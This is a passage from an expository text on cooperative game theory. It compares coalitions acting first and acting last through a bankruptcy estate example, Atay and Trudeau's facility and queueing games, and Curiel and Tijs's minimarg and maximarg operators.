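A bankrupt estate is worth 200, and three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300. A coalition that reaches the bank first takes the sum of its claims or the whole estate, whichever is smaller, so F(S) = min(200, sum of S's claims). A coalition that arrives last gets whatever is left after the others have collected:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
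|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

In both games, a coalition's worth depends only on its total claim w. F is min(200, w), a concave function of w, so F is a concave game. L is max(0, w − 400), where 400 is the amount by which total claims exceed the estate. This function is convex, so L is a convex game.

In this case, the two games are dual. After N∖S has collected, 200 − F(N∖S) remains, which is both L(S) and the worth of S in the dual of F. The anti-core of F and the core of L are therefore the same set, namely the divisions of 200 in which no creditor receives a negative amount and creditor 1 receives at most 100. Its corners are (0, 200, 0), (0, 0, 200), (100, 100, 0) and (100, 0, 100).

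The two games also have the same Shapley value, about (33.3, 83.3, 83.3), which is what the creditors collect on average if they run to the bank in a random order. Barry O'Neill proposed this rule in 1982. The nucleolus of L is (50, 75, 75), the division that the Talmud prescribes for this estate and these claims.

F and L are dual exactly when F(S) + L(N∖S) = v(N) for every S, meaning that the players still earn v(N) in total if S acts first in its own interest and the others then respond in theirs. This holds in the bankruptcy problem and the airport game because, regardless of who acts first, the creditors collect the whole estate and the airlines build the same runway. In the shared facility, the games are dual if each player needs a fixed number of units, but not if players decide how much to buy after seeing the price.

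### When outsiders' actions help

When outsiders' actions give a coalition more options, acting first is the coalition's worst case and acting last is better. By the same argument as before, the anti-core of the game where coalitions act last lies inside the core of the game where they act first, but that anti-core can now be empty.

Atay and Trudeau show this by changing the costs in the shared facility so that units become cheaper as the players buy more. The first four units now cost 14, 9, 7 and 3, and each later unit costs 1. Player 1 still values two units at 6 and 3, player 2 values two at 12 and 6, and player 3 values three at 12, 8 and 4. All three players together earn 15 by buying seven units. Acting first, players 2 and 3 earn 8 together, and every other coalition of one or two players earns nothing.

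If player 1 acts last, players 2 and 3 have already bought five units, so he pays 1 for each of his and earns 7. If player 2 acts last, players 1 and 3 have bought nothing, because the first units are too expensive for them, so player 2 earns nothing. Player 3 also earns nothing when acting last. The upper bounds are therefore 7, 0 and 0, which add up to less than 15, so the anti-core is empty.

The earlier proof fails because a coalition that acts last depends on what the outsiders have already done. The outsiders ignore how their purchases benefit others and buy too little, so the coalition cannot carry out its part of the best plan at the cost the proof assumes. In the earlier case, outsiders could only take options away, so a coalition that acted first did not depend on them.

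Acting last may not be a coalition's best case. Player 3 could buy three units first, at a loss of 6. Player 1 would then buy two units, and player 2 could buy two more at a cost of 1 each and earn 16. Players 2 and 3 would together earn 10, compared with 8 if they both acted last.

In this example, the core of the worst-case game is non-empty because it contains the equal division. But in *Queueing games with an endogenous number of machines*, Atay and Trudeau report that the core of the worst-case game is sometimes empty. In their model, players may buy extra machines, and a coalition can use free time on machines that others have bought.

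Some problems of this kind do have a non-empty anti-core. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2006) consider customers who need a connection to a supplier and can get one through outsiders who are already connected. Suppose it costs 4 to connect customer 1 to the supplier, 6 to connect customer 2, and 2 to link the two customers. The cheapest network costs 6. Each customer needs only the link if the other is already connected, so the upper bounds on payoffs require each to pay at least 2. Customer 1 therefore pays between 2 and 4. If each customer can instead refuse to pay more than the cost of connecting alone, customer 1 pays between 0 and 4, so the inclusion is again strict.

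### Turning any game into a convex and a concave one

Atay and Trudeau derive both worths from the underlying problem, whereas Curiel and Tijs (1991), in *Minimarg and maximarg operators*, start from a given game v. Each order in which the players can enter gives a marginal vector. The minimarg operator replaces v(S) with the smallest total that S receives in any marginal vector, and the maximarg operator replaces it with the largest. If the members of S enter first, they receive exactly v(S), so the minimarg operator never raises a worth and the maximarg operator never lowers one. The two resulting games are dual, because S receives the least exactly when N∖S receives the most.

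In the running example with a = 0.8, the marginal vectors are the arrangements of 0, 0.8 and 0.2:

| Game | One player | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Minimarg | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Maximarg | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

For three players, applying the minimarg operator once always gives a convex game, and applying the maximarg operator once always gives a concave game. For every coalition S, the marginal vector that gives S the least is in the core of the minimarg game and gives S exactly its worth in that game. The minimarg game is therefore exact, and every exact three-player game is convex.

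With more players, exact games need not be convex, so one application may not produce a convex game. Curiel and Tijs proved that repeated application leads, in the limit, to a convex game and a concave game that are dual to each other. The minimarg operator leaves a game unchanged only if every marginal vector gives each coalition at least its worth. By Ichiishi's theorem, the games with this property are exactly the convex games.

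The core of the minimarg game contains the core of v, since no coalition's worth has risen and the worth of N is unchanged. The minimarg core can therefore be non-empty when the core of v is empty. At a = 0.8, it is the whole Weber set of v, but only because the worth of each pair has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. Two players who can earn 0.8 together in v would still reject any division that gives them less in total.
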